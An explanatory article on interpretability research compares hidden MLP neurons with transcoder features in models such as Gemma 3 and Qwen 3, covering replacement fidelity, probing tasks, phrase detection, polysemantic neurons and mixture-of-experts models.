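Ameisen and colleagues found that thresholded neurons made a much worse replacement model than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated this test on Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons in each layer, and at first got the same result. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output of the neurons they kept. The map gives each neuron a new output vector that is still the same on every input, so the neurons can still be used as nodes.

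After this correction, the pruned neurons gave lower KL divergence from the original model's predictions than the transcoders did, across the models tested. Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs better. The researchers infer that part of what transcoders reconstruct has little influence on the model's predictions.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the linear maps were trained partly on KL divergence itself, while the transcoders were used as published. Some of the improvement may come from this extra training, and a similar correction might help transcoders. The transcoders led in reconstruction, but the neurons did better when a second linear map was added from the layer's input straight to its output. However, like the skip connection in a skip transcoder, this second map has no nodes to interpret.

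Features and neurons were closer on the replacement score, the share of influence in an attribution graph that doesn't pass through error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than graphs from pruned neurons, but graphs from the researchers' own transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features per token, did not.

### Phrases, weak activations and polysemantic neurons

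Neurons did well on a common test of whether a dictionary contains known concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained classifiers on one or a few units to perform 113 tasks, such as detecting sentiment or the language of a text. Classifiers on neurons had a higher average score than classifiers on dictionary features in all nine pairs of models and dictionaries. But a classifier can score well even when no unit stands for the concept, as a test on two-word phrases shows.

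They took 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security", and chose the single unit in the first six layers that best detected each one. Classifiers on neurons separated the phrases well, especially when they could use eight neurons. The researchers then looked at the text on which the chosen unit was most active and checked whether it contained the phrase:

| Model | Neurons | Transcoder features |
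|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.6% | 21.7% |

Each phrase like this is rare, so a wide dictionary can give it its own feature, while neurons seem to detect it only along with many other things. The Qwen figure is for a Matryoshka transcoder. A plain transcoder had almost the same classification accuracy but contained the phrase only 2.6% of the time, so whether a dictionary has such features depends heavily on how it is trained.

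The researchers tested interpretability more generally by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 ten texts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asking it to assign a new text to one of the two. Neurons and features scored about equally when all the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but neurons did noticeably worse than features when the texts covered the whole range of activation strengths.

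Labelling a unit from its top texts, as is usual, therefore makes neurons look more specific than they are. This is a problem for circuits, because the neuron that matters on a prompt may be only moderately active there. The features' advantage in this test is also more relevant to the old claim about interpretability than the crowdworker ratings are, because the test uses hidden neurons. But the judge was a language model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski ran no systematic human evaluation.

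### What each side can still claim

The best argument for transcoders now is that they can separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons. On a prompt that asks for a translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three such neurons in layer 22. The transcoder has features specific to red that each combine two to four neurons. On texts where one of these features is active, the activations of its neurons form a cluster separate from those in unrelated uses. A graph of neurons would need three confusingly labelled nodes to show what the transcoder shows with one clear node. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity, though they aren't certain that the model itself represents phrases and colours as separate features.

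Neurons seem to be the better unit in late layers and for studying what the original MLP computes. They need no extra training, don't change from one run to the next, and can be used to control behaviour. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, researchers used a neuron graph to find 41 neurons related to apology and distress. Reversing and strengthening the outputs of these neurons lowered the share of conversations with a high distress rating from 66% to 31%, with almost no change on two general benchmarks. Any claim that a dictionary gives smaller or more faithful circuits should now include hidden neurons as a baseline, as both papers recommend.

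The balance may also depend on the model. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs let models represent more features without losing sparsity. Much of the early evidence for dictionaries came from Pythia-70M and GPT-2, which have ungated MLPs. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs, have far more neurons per layer. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the chosen neuron's top text contained the phrase 20.1% of the time, close to the result for Qwen's transcoder. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons in a layer, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features has slightly too few to give each neuron one feature for positive activations and another for negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against using transcoders less than four times as wide as the MLP, which in practice means not using transcoders on these models.

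A third approach is to train the language model itself to have sparse circuits, as in work by Gao and colleagues (2025) that Arora and colleagues cite. Their transformers have sparse weights, meaning that most possible connections are absent, which makes the model's own parts easier to trace and removes the need for a separate dictionary. But this approach requires training a new model, so it can't explain how an existing one such as Llama or Claude reaches an answer.
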